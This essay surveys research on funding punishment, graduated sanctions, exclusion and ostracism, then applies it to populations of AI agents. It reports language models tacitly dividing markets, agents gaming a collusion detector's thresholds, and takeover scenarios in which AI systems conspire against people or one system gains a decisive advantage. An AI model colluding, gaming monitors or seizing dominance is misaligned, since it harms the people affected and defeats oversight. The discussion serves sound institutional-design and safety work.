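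In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) showed that agents who fund punishment can prevail without rewards or the option to stay out. His agents interact with their neighbours on a grid, and he tracked whether the levies covered the cost of all the fines. In one set of simulations, the levy was 1, and agents that contributed but didn't pay it were fined half as much as deviants. When the full fine was 1.99, skipping the levy cost slightly less than paying it, and non-payers eliminated the payers. When the full fine was 2.01, payers eliminated the non-payers.

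Perc found that a fund could remain solvent with up to half of the population deviating, but never with even a small share of contributors who didn't pay the levy. He also found that the disappearance of those contributors does not guarantee solvency, because there can still be too many deviants for the fund to afford if fines are small and the pot pays little.

Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, claims that punishment can solve two free-rider problems, failure to contribute to the public good and failure to pay for punishment, without relying on voluntary participation, reputation or fixed neighbours. In his model, contributors can pay into a fund that punishes deviants, and deviants can pay into one that punishes contributors. Each fund spends part of its money fining non-payers on its own side. Contributors who paid for punishment took over when the return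 on the public good was high enough and fines were effective enough. Punishment died out when a fund spent too little or almost all of its money on fining non-payers. The worst outcome, a population of deviants that punished anyone who contributed, occurred when fines were effective but the return on the public good was low.

The claim is stronger than the evidence for it, because Salahshour showed that a fund can win from a favourable start, but not that a few payers could establish one among deviants. His simulations started with the four types equally common, so about a quarter of the agents were already contributing and paying for punishment. He also found that universal deviation remains stable at ordinary rates of return. He and Perc also differ on the effect of neighbours. In Salahshour's model, fines often had to be more effective for punishment to spread when agents were placed on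 a grid.

In all four models, the fund lasts only if those who skip the levy are fined. The models differ mainly in how a fund can begin, which matters less to a designer who can make the levy compulsory from the first round.

### Which rules people choose

A sanctioning institution can only help people who accept it, and at first they may prefer to avoid one. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose repeatedly between a public goods game in which members could reward and punish one another and one in which they could do neither. Most participants started in the version without sanctions. According to the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes, the entire population eventually moved to the version with sanctions and cooperated strongly. Researchers have also offered language models a choice of this kind.

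Members in that experiment imposed sanctions individually, so it showed that people will accept sanctions, but didn't test whether they will pay for a fund to impose them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) added such a fund in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*. They divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, everyone chose to play without punishment, with peer punishment or with a fund, or to stay out and receive a small payment. Contributing cost 1 unit and gave the other players a total of 3 units. Paying into the fund cost another 0.5 units. In half of the groups, the fund fined only deviants. In the other half, it also fined contributors who hadn't paid into it.

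Six of the nine groups in the second condition settled on the fund, compared with none in the first. People who had chosen to play under the fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when it did not punish non-payers, but in 3,155 of 3,174 when it fined them. Across all versions, people contributed to the game in 49% of decisions in the first condition and 88% in the second.

Players earned no more under the fund than under peer punishment. In groups whose fund fined non-payers, average earnings were 4.46 units a round under the fund and 4.49 under peer punishment. Full cooperation would have earned them 4.5 under the fund and 5 under peer punishment, so they earned nearly the maximum under the fund but lost most of peer punishment's potential advantage to free riding and fines. Players who punished their peers averaged only 3.78.

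Peer punishment still did well, although players in that version chose to punish in only 9% of decisions. Free riding stayed at 16%, and three of the nine groups in each condition settled on peer punishment. Zhang and colleagues note that their design did not allow revenge or the punishment of cooperators, both of which would have made peer punishment less attractive. The design also ruled out a corrupt fund. Every player saw what each strategy had earned after each round, so agents that can't compare earnings may find the better arrangement less easily.

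Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), whose experiment Zhang and colleagues summarise, let players punish those who had not paid for punishment. This option greatly increased payments into a punishment fund but hardly affected peer punishment.

### Judging, proportion and repair

In these models, the operator always knows who broke the rule and fines every offence alike. Communities that manage shared resources also face doubtful cases and offenders they want to keep as members. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied mountain pastures, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries whose users enforced their own rules, sometimes by paying a guard. In the communities whose arrangements lasted, she found *graduated sanctions*, penalties that rise with repeated offences and also depend on how serious the offence is.

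Graduated sanctions reduce the damage from mistaken judgments. Suppose that in each round the operator has a 50% chance of convicting a deviant and a 10% chance of convicting an innocent contributor. An agent that deviates every round is five times as likely as a contributor to be convicted in a given round, but 125 times as likely to be convicted three rounds in a row (12.5% versus 0.1%). An operator that fines an agent for its first two convictions and expels it only after three in a row will expel few innocent agents, as long as its mistakes are independent. If a flaw in its detector makes it convict the same agent repeatedly, the later convictions add no evidence of guilt.

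The operator should not count all convictions, however old, because it would eventually expel everyone. A constant deviant would reach its third conviction after six rounds on average, and an innocent contributor would after thirty. Agents should therefore be able to regain good standing through a run of observed good conduct, but not just by waiting, as Cairn allows.

A judge can also fund enforcement by charging members fees instead of a levy. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the private judges at medieval trade fairs, where merchants from distant towns dealt with people they might never meet again. In the model, a judge who cannot seize property keeps a record of unpaid judgments and charges traders to consult it.

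Suppose two agents agree to exchange services. Each service costs its provider 1 token and is worth 5 to the recipient. The judge charges each agent 0.2 tokens to look up the other.

1. Both agents consult the judge. If either has an unpaid judgment, they do not trade.
2. If both deliver, each gains 5 − 1 − 0.2 = 3.8 tokens.
3. If one cheats, the victim can appeal for 0.5 tokens, and the judge awards it 3 tokens in damages.
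4. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the debt, and nobody trades with the cheat until it pays.

An agent that cheats and then pays damages ends with 1.8 tokens, less than it would earn by trading honestly. If it refuses to pay, it saves 3 tokens but gives up 3.8 in each later trade, so it pays as long as it expects at least one more trade. The judge needs no power beyond keeping accurate records that traders consult.

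Milgrom and colleagues give traders a reason to consult the judge by allowing only those that paid for a consultation beforehand to appeal. An agent that skips the fee saves 0.2 tokens but loses the trade, because its partner then has no reason to deal honestly with it. An agent gains nothing from second-order free riding because each agent buys protection for itself. This works for trades between identifiable partners, but a deviant in the five-agent game harms everybody, so victims might still leave the appeal to one another.

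Delegating the decision can also protect cooperators. An experiment by Fehr found that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided on sanctions.

Software agents are also difficult to sanction because some cannot remember being punished. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that edit a shared knowledge base, combines Ostrom's graduated sanctions with measures that work without deterrence. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning, then a limit on how often it can act, then a suspension of its privileges, and finally a ban. A limit or suspension reduces the damage an agent can do even if it learns nothing from it.

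*Deliberative Curation* has a separate procedure, quarantine, for agents that are merely malfunctioning. A quarantined agent's votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it moves no closer to a ban and can resume full participation after repair. At higher levels of the ladder, the system notifies the agent's operator, who can often fix the fault directly. *Governance by Design* (2026) also identifies a need for sanctions short of exclusion in agent societies that can only hide offenders, since these societies cannot deter an agent without excluding it.

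### A published ladder for AI sellers

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a ladder of this kind on language models that run competing firms. Two firms sell the same two products and decide in each round how much of each to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Both firms can earn more by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product. Earlier research had found that language models do this without being told to collude and without being able to communicate.

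The experimenters compared three conditions. In the first, they told the agents only to maximise profit. In the second, they added a written ban on collusion and market division to the prompt, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, they used a *governance graph*, a public list of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back to active. One program checks the market data for signs of collusion, and another imposes the sanctions.

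The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A firm could earn credits for consecutive rounds of better conduct and spend them to reduce its penalties. Each round, each firm received a notice of its own status, the other firm's status and what it had to do to recover.

The experimenters tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran every condition 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the level expected from independent competitors.

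| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the average score for all six pairings. The written ban had little overall effect, and the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The experimenters adjusted the fines and credits in pilot runs but fixed the rules before collecting these results.

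The institution acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of sanctions alone was usually not enough to make the agents behave. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough. This requirement probably limited the damage from false alarms, though the experiment doesn't show how many alarms were false.

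The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the detector measured specialisation and concentration, the two components of the collusion score. The notices also told firms to diversify across products. A firm could therefore lower its score by producing some of each product, whether or not it competed harder. The fall in profit is not clear evidence of stronger competition, since part of it came from the fines. Finding out whether customers were better off would require comparing prices and total output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

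The notices also make it difficult to isolate the effect of the fines, because the agents with only a written ban got no feedback on their conduct or instructions for recovery. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would show how much the fines contributed. Even so, the experiment gives designers good reason not to rely on a written ban alone.

The experimenters supplied both programs, so no firm in this market had to pay for enforcement or decide to enforce. The experiment provides little evidence about whether independent operators would fund such an institution, but a platform that controls access can avoid that problem by supplying the programs itself.

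In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that experiments should evaluate a model together with the institution it works under. Agents that behave well individually can still exhaust a shared resource or punish one another in a cascade. The researchers focus on sanctions without calling for more of them, and ask whether agents can understand a sanction and whether it is legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

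Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose testing institutions across repeated dilemmas with different resources, mixes of agents, enforcement methods and routes to repair. The governance-graph experiment is a beginning by that standard, since it varied the models but used one market, two firms and one enforcement design.

### Who checks the operator

An operator that holds the fund and judges violations can abuse both powers. In the five-agent game, an agent that skips the levy and its contribution and avoids any fine ends with 52 tokens instead of 38, so it would pay the operator up to 14 tokens to ignore the violation. The deterrence condition therefore applies to the operator too. Suppose the operator earns 1 token a round from the levies and loses its position if members discover the bribe. If discovery is certain, refusing a 14-token bribe is more profitable only if the operator expects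 more than 14 further rounds of income. If members discover half of all bribes, it must expect more than 28 rounds.

Paying the operator more makes its position more valuable but raises the levy. Letting it keep the fines is worse, because it could then take 24 tokens by convicting an innocent agent.

Models of pool punishment explain little about how a sanctioning institution is set up. Sigmund and colleagues explicitly leave open who oversees the enforcers. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) point out in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that the argument for central punishment presupposes a legitimate authority. In their experiment, groups without one tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by punishing. This may explain how central enforcement begins, but the strongest agent would also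 be the hardest for the others to punish.

Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to give honest traders a false record unless they pay him. They argued that the prospect of future fees can keep him honest if traders stop consulting a judge who does this. Traders must therefore learn of the extortion and be able to do without him. If a platform's operator acts as judge and also controls access to the market, agents may be unable to do without it, so a designer should let them take their records and deposits elsewhere.

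A governance graph limits what the operator can do unnoticed. The operator publishes the rules before play begins, along with a code computed from their text, so that anyone can detect a later change. The enforcement program can impose only the sanctions that the rules list, and it records each one in a log with the evidence and the rule that authorised it. Because the detector applies fixed formulas to public data, an auditor can repeat its calculations. But this audit only establishes that the operator followed its own rules, so it would find no fault in the log even if the rules measured the wrong thing, as they may have done in the market experiment.

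Somebody outside the system therefore has to judge the rules themselves. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) holds that legitimate human authority should decide the goals, priorities and acceptable risks of such institutions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise argue that people should have a say in the institutions' values as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design and run the institutions themselves.

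People cannot review every case in a large population, but they can review a random sample. If one conviction in ten is wrong and reviewers can recognise the wrong ones, checking 22 convictions gives them about a 90% chance of finding at least one. They also need to sample cases where the operator took no action, because an operator that accepts bribes to ignore offences does not produce wrongful convictions.

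## Excluding deviants and forming coalitions against them

Agents can exclude a deviant without an operator's help, and may have a selfish reason to do so. In the five-agent game, removing a deviant raises each contributor's payoff from 32 tokens a round to 40. Unlike a fine, exclusion produces this gain whether or not the deviant reforms.

### When exclusion pays the excluder

Suppose removing the deviant costs 40 tokens in total. An agent that pays the full amount recovers it in five rounds, and four agents that pay 10 each recover their share within two. Exclusion is a better investment than a fine, but each agent would still prefer that the other three pay.

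*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) works out when the investment is good enough to overcome the free riding. In its model, members of a large population meet in random groups for a single round, and agents tend to copy whoever earns more. Besides contributors and deviants, the population includes excluders, which contribute and also pay a fee for each deviant they shut out. Excluded deviants get nothing from the pot.

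With the numbers from the five-agent game, a lone excluder among four deviants shuts out all four and keeps all of its doubled contribution, which is 40 tokens before paying for the exclusions. The deviants have 20 tokens each. The excluder ends up with more than a deviant if each exclusion costs less than 5 tokens, so cheap exclusion, unlike costly punishment, can spread from a single agent.

Excluders can also compete with contributors that leave exclusion to others. Within any one group, a contributor that doesn't pay to exclude deviants earns more than an excluder. But such a contributor sometimes lands in a group with no excluder, where each deviant costs it 8 tokens. An excluder avoids this loss because it can exclude the deviants itself. If an exclusion costs less than 8 tokens, excluders therefore earn more on average as long as they are rare enough.

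Excluders need to make up only about 11% of the population to keep deviants out. A deviant ends with 52 tokens in a group without an excluder and 20 in a group with one. It would get 40 by contributing, so deviating earns less on average once more than about three-eighths of groups contain an excluder.

| Fee per exclusion | Can one excluder spread among deviants? | Excluders gain on other contributors until they reach | Is that enough to keep deviants out? |
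|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 21% | Yes |
| 5.5 | No | 12% | Barely |
| 7 | No | 4% | No |

A removal that costs 40 tokens is far too expensive if it lasts only one round. As a rough guide, it has to keep the deviant out for more than five rounds before the cost falls below 8 tokens a round, and for more than eight before it falls below 5. If the deviant can return under a new name, the exclusion may never last that long.

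Sasaki and Uchida describe several conditions under which the advantage disappears. If excluders have to pay for monitoring even when there are no deviants, contributors that don't monitor earn more and replace them. If each excluder can remove only one deviant, a lone excluder shares its pot with the three remaining deviants and ends with less than 10 tokens, so exclusion cannot start among deviants. Increasing the group to 50 agents lowers the 5-token limit to about 0.4 and the 8-token limit to 0.8. In the five-agent game, deviants win if fewer than about 11% of exclusion attempts succeed, however little each attempt costs.

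The advantage also depends on what the agents share. In the five-agent game, the pot is divided among the members, so removing a free rider leaves more for the rest. If each token instead returned 0.4 to every member, regardless of the group's size, the contributors would get 32 tokens both before and after the removal. Expelling a free rider therefore benefits agents that share a computing budget but not agents that share a document.

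Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) point out in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* that in groups that lose by shrinking, ostracism hurts the remaining members as well as the outcast, which makes the threat less believable. They show that ostracism can still sustain cooperation.

In models where exclusion and punishment compete, exclusion tends to win. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, found that it did so whether agents acted individually or through a fund. Individual exclusion also beat exclusion through a fund, but the fund did better when agents excluded those who had not contributed to enforcement. Sigmund and colleagues found the same pattern for fines. However, exclusion may not keep cooperation stable. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*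 (2022) finds that cooperation rises and falls in cycles in a model where excluded agents miss all the remaining rounds.

### Voting members out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let students at Brown University vote one another out of a group. Sixteen people played together for 15 periods. In each period, everyone received 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar put in the common account paid 20 cents to each member. Members then saw what the others had contributed and could vote to expel any of them. An expulsion needed the votes of half the current members, each of whom paid 25 cents if it succeeded. Failed votes were free, but everyone could see them. Expelled members spent the rest of the game in a second group, where they received half as much money and could not vote.

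Without voting, contributions fell from 67% of members' money in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same people played again with voting, contributions started at 83% and reached about 98% by the twelfth period. In other sessions, people played twice with voting, and the second time every remaining member contributed everything in periods ten through thirteen.

Groups expelled few people to achieve this, between 1.25 and 4.5 on average depending on the session and the members' experience. People who received votes, but too few to be expelled, took them as a warning and contributed more in the next period. Average earnings, including those of expelled members, were higher in all 12 games with voting than in any of the four without it.

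Expelling a member cost the others more in lost contributions than in fees. Most expelled members had contributed something in their last period, just over 6 dollars on average. Had they continued, every other member would have received about 1.20 dollars a period. Each contributed dollar paid every member the same amount regardless of group size, so an expulsion did not increase anyone's share. If all the players had cared only about money and had known this about one another, none of them should have voted to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some people are willing to punish free riders for its own sake, but a designer cannot assume that AI agents are willing to do so.

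The people who contributed most cast fewer votes against low contributors than others did, which is further evidence that cooperating and enforcing are separate traits. Cooperation also seems to have rested mainly on fear of expulsion, because contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when members could not vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the constant threat kept members from learning to trust one another.

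Groups can also screen agents before they join. In simulations by Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014, *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*), cooperation collapsed when anyone could join a group but lasted when every member had to approve each candidate. Requiring unanimous approval also lets any one member block a newcomer, even if only to keep out a competitor.

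### Gossip followed by exclusion

In a vote like the one at Brown, everyone has seen what everyone else did. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied groups of strangers who had to rely on what others told them. Their 216 participants played three games of six rounds each, in groups of four, and no two people met twice in the same game. Each person had 10 points a round to keep or contribute, and in the basic game they could do nothing else. In the gossip game, players could also send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the third game, the recipients could also vote to exclude someone, and anyone who received two votes sat out the coming round and earned nothing.

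Out of a possible 60 points, participants contributed 17.5 on average in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. The last average includes zeros for participants while they were excluded, which happened in 15% of cases. When allowed to play, they contributed about 8.4 of their 10 points per round. Gossip alone slowed the decline in contributions but didn't stop it. When recipients of gossip could also exclude people, contributions rose from round to round.

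Temporary exclusion also seems to have made people more cooperative. Excluded participants contributed 2.86 points more in the round after exclusion than in the round before it, while the others raised their contributions by 0.26 points over the same period. Nobody excluded the highest contributor in a group. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because groups of three had less to invest, but by the fifth round participants earned more in this game than in the other two.

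When only three people played, the experimenters cut the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, so each contributed point still returned half a point to each member. Removing a free rider therefore didn't increase anyone's share, just as in the voting experiment. Both experiments show that people will exclude free riders without the direct gain that drives exclusion in Sasaki and Uchida's model, but neither tests whether agents that care only about that gain would exclude them.

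Gossip's own effect on cooperation is less certain. In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) object that many studies, including that of Feinberg and colleagues, compare gossip with people knowing nothing about one another's past. Cooperation might therefore improve because people know others' reputations, however they learn them. In their own experiment, gossip mostly reduced cooperation unless people used it to help those they told.

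Other experiments support reputation and exclusion over fines. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) found that the option to gossip raised cooperation and earnings in a four-round game. Three-to-one fines reduced earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation. They did raise cooperation in the last two rounds, however, and such a short game leaves little time for their benefits to outweigh their costs. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* cites Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, who similarly found that ostracism raised contributions and net earnings, while monetary punishment did not raise net earnings.

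Experimenters, including Solda and Villeval (2020) in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, have also varied how long exclusion lasts. Longer exclusion has generally led to more cooperation within the group, so a designer might be tempted to make exclusion permanent.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

Permanent exclusion can stop victims from reporting deviants, even though it looks like the strongest threat available. A victim that reports a deviant in a lasting community also loses a partner, whereas people in Feinberg's game lost nothing by reporting a free rider, because they would never meet that person again. Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that this loss can make permanent ostracism useless.

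Three agents, A, B and C, meet in pairs at random times. Each pair runs a joint project and chooses its size, *s*. If both partners work, each gains *s* tokens. If one shirks, it gains *s + s²* and the partner that worked loses *s²*. Larger projects are better for both partners if both work, but also more tempting to shirk on. Only the two partners see what happened. Agents can hide their past dealings from others but cannot invent any.

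Suppose an agent's future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today. The largest project agents can sustain then depends on who learns about cheating.

1. If only the victim responds, projects can be as large as 1. An agent that shirks gains 2 tokens today and loses the partner, while one that works gains 1 today and 1 in the future.
2. If both other agents always learned of the cheating and shunned the cheat forever, projects could grow to 2. Shirking would gain 6 tokens. Working would gain 2 today and 2 in the future from each of two partners, which is also 6.
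3. If C has to learn about the cheating from B, the plan fails. Suppose A has cheated B, and B now meets C. If B tells the truth, both shun A forever. B and C then have only each other, so their projects shrink to 1 and B can expect 2 tokens. If B says nothing, C agrees to a project of size 2, and B can shirk and gain 6.

B hides A's offence because, with A expelled, B has less to lose by mistreating C. Before the offence, B treated C well partly because A might respond if it didn't. Ali and Miller prove that the same temptation to hide offences limits every scheme of permanent ostracism in their setting. Agents report truthfully only if each pair's projects are no larger than the two partners could have sustained by themselves, so the threat of ostracism doesn't support any larger projects.

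Readmission solves this problem because B can look forward to working with A again if A will eventually return. If B cheated C, it would lose its own good standing and might still be waiting for readmission when A comes back. In the example, four agents are enough for temporary ostracism to support larger projects than permanent ostracism does. Each deviant returns at its own random time. If all of them returned at once, the scheme Ali and Miller constructed would do no better than two-party enforcement, so a designer should avoid general amnesties. A deviant might also earn readmission by working for a partner that does nothing in return. This can support even larger projects, although Ali and Miller managed to construct such a scheme only for three agents.

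If forgiveness is too risky, the designer can make meetings public. When C knows that A and B have met, C can infer from B's refusal to show what happened that something went wrong. Agents could sign and time-stamp an entry in a public register before each deal. Permanent ostracism would then work, provided they could also prove how the deal went. If the register proves only that A and B met, both will claim that all went well, A to avoid ostracism and B to cheat C. Ratings tied to payments, which Xiong and colleagues recommend for open registries, have the same weakness, because a payment shows that a deal took place but not that the seller kept its side of it.

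### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case of ostracism among traders involved forgiveness, though historians disagree about how much ostracism there was. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who shipped goods around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) concluded from these letters that the merchants formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, passed on news of misconduct and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

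Greif also explained why merchants would boycott an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent with a clean record expects future work that he would lose by cheating, so a modest wage is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has no such prospects and would need a higher wage to stay honest. Merchants avoid him because he is more expensive to hire, so nobody has to punish those who break the boycott.

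Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that the traders used courts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* that many of the legal cases they cite, such as those about the estates of dead merchants, had nothing to do with overseas agents. He maintained that courts played only a marginal part in relations with agents.

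Scholars may never be able to settle the matter from the letters, because a boycott that deters cheating leaves few cases to write about. Greif's argument about wages is sound as theory whichever side is right. But because the history is disputed, the Maghribi traders are weak evidence that ostracism can sustain trade without courts.

### Punishing only when enough others will join

Greif's merchants could each refuse to hire a cheat without waiting for the rest. Agents that have to confront a deviant directly need to know first how many others will take part. Boyd and colleagues modelled this with groups of 18. When a group forms, agents willing to punish send a signal, at some loss to themselves. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. If too few signal, they do neither, so they lose only what they gave up to signal. That loss is large enough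 that agents don't gain by bluffing.

The model also assumes that each punisher loses less when more of them act together. If a lone punisher would lose *k* by punishing somebody, each of *n* punishers loses *k ÷ n²*. Two punishers each lose a quarter of what one would lose alone, and half as much in total.

The threshold reduces free riding because, when a group has exactly as many punishers as it needs, punishment and cooperation both end if one drops out. If there are more than enough, a punisher does better by leaving the work to the others. The population therefore settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. When cooperation produced twice what cooperators gave up, punishers survived only if they waited for at least three others before punishing.

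Rare punishers still have trouble spreading, because they mostly signal in vain. Boyd and colleagues found that punishers could spread from small numbers if group members were somewhat related, as in hunter-gatherer bands. Punishers might spread in a similar way among AI agents if copies of the same program meet more often than by chance.

The assumption of strength in numbers is reasonable when the target can fight back. It is less reasonable for a fine that a platform deducts automatically, because the total cost of imposing the fine is the same however many agents share it. Without this assumption, punishers in the model have to be much more common before punishment becomes stable. A designer should therefore use signals of readiness to punish mainly for removing an agent that will resist.

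Agents also have to agree on what deserves punishment. Suppose a seller gains 12 tokens by cheating and loses 8 for every customer that leaves. If only one customer leaves, the seller still gains 4 tokens overall, so that customer gives up its own trade without deterring the cheating. If two leave, the seller loses 4 tokens overall.

*What Is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) analyses a situation like this in which each buyer has its own idea of what counts as wrongful. The proposed solution is a public institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable. When the institution judges conduct wrongful, each buyer boycotts because it expects the other to do the same. The institution needs no power to compel anyone. Buyers will act even on judgments they disagree with, provided the rules protect them often enough from conduct they do mind. They must also be able to predict how the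 rules will apply to new cases, which is one reason Hadfield and Weingast give for making law public, clear and stable. For someone designing an agent population, a single public verdict is therefore more useful than several private warnings, even if the warnings contain the same information.

### Strong deviants and their allies

People have coordinated like this against the most powerful members of their groups. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) surveyed small societies and found that their members restrained would-be rulers with criticism, ridicule and disobedience. If that failed, they sometimes deserted, expelled or killed them. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case among the ǃKung of southern Africa in which a community ambushed a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying, and afterwards both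 men and women stabbed the body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility.

Boehm (2012) describes another precaution in *Moral Origins*. A group that had decided to kill somebody often asked one of his close relatives to do it. Relatives were the people most likely to seek revenge, so this turned the deviant's potential allies into enforcers.

In *The Goodness Paradox*, Wrangham (2019) argues that such killings changed human nature. Once people had language, weaker men could plan together to kill a bully when he could not defend himself, at little risk to themselves. Over some 300,000 years, he believes, this made humans less prone to violent outbursts. The evidence for killings so long ago is indirect, mostly from skeletons and recent foragers. Boehm's cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that a group can remove a member whom nobody in it could defeat alone. Wrangham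 also recognises that a coalition able to kill a tyrant can kill someone who merely refuses to conform.

The formula *k ÷ n²* roughly estimates how many enforcers it takes to remove a strong deviant. Suppose that removing an ordinary deviant would cost an agent acting alone 40 tokens, and that each of the deviant's allies would add another 40 to that cost. Suppose also that no agent will pay more than 10.

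| Target | Cost to a lone enforcer | Enforcers needed | Enforcers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deviant | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary deviant with one ally | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary deviant with two allies | 120 | 4 | 2 |
| Deviant four times as strong | 160 | 4 | 4 |
| Deviant nine times as strong | 360 | 6 | 4 |

An ally protects a deviant by more than the strength it adds, because it also leaves the pool of enforcers. Two allies are enough to make an ordinary deviant safe, while a deviant without allies would have to be more than four times as strong. Enforcers should therefore try to detach a deviant's allies first, for example by offering them readmission if they leave the deviant. A target four times as strong requires only twice as many enforcers if they gain strength from numbers, but four times as many if they simply divide a fixed burden.

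### Whether AI agents would unite against a harmful one

AI agents may find it easier than people to signal readiness and act at the same moment. Whether they would do so to protect people is disputed.

Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether AI systems share their values than about whether they live under the same law. AI agents with different goals would need property and contracts to deal with one another. If some of them robbed people, the others would have to fear that the law might not protect them next. This would give them a selfish reason to defend the law, including the part that protects people.

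Hanson's argument fails if AI agents can keep enforcing the law among themselves while no longer protecting people under it. Hadfield and Weingast's model gives some reason to think they could, because a common rule has to satisfy only those whose boycotts are needed to enforce it. If people come to contribute little to enforcement, AI agents could adopt a rule that no longer protects people and still deter one another just as well. Human legal systems have often protected citizens' property while letting citizens take the property of outsiders.

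*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that designers can make it hard for AI systems to conspire by training them in different ways, giving them separate tasks, keeping them from communicating and rewarding some of them for finding faults in the work of others. A conspiracy then stays hidden only if every system that could expose it keeps silent. If 20 systems each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

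That figure depends heavily on the agents being independent. Twenty copies of one model would probably all report or all stay silent, which brings the chance back down towards 10%. Agents can also collude without communicating, as the language models did when they divided markets between them. Isolation can fail too, as it did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Some agents refused to take part, but refusing does not stop the rest. Those agents did not work under the conditions Drexler proposes, so the incident doesn't refute him, but it does show that a designer cannot assume those conditions will hold.

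In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects such precautions to stop working once AI systems are capable enough. Systems that can reason about one another's code could make agreements that people can neither check nor join. He thinks 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and not with humanity. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect agents with different goals to find terms they can all accept, but they disagree about whether those terms would include people. No experiment with present systems can settle that disagreement.

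A coalition might also form too late. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers the possibility that one system gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that this was unlikely because progress comes from many small innovations that spread among competitors. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to improve itself could pull ahead before others caught up.

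We can use the figures in the table to estimate how much time a coalition might have. Four enforcers that will each pay up to 10 tokens can remove a deviant up to four times as strong as an ordinary one. If its strength doubles every month relative to theirs, they have two months. With 49 enforcers, they can remove one about 600 times as strong, so they have just over nine months. Having twelve times as many enforcers gives them only about seven more months, so when a deviant is growing that fast, acting early matters more than recruiting.

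A designer could make early action possible by limiting how much money or computing power any one agent may hold and having the others act against an agent as soon as it exceeds the limit. The drawback is that they will sometimes exclude an agent that has harmed nobody.

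## Checking whether enforcement is stable

A designer can check on paper whether an enforcement scheme would last, by working out whether anyone gains by departing from it. Five questions cover most of the ways in which such schemes fail:

1. Does a single deviant gain?
2. Does a single non-enforcer gain?
3. Can enforcement start when enforcers are rare?
4. Does it survive mistakes?
5. How many deviants break it?

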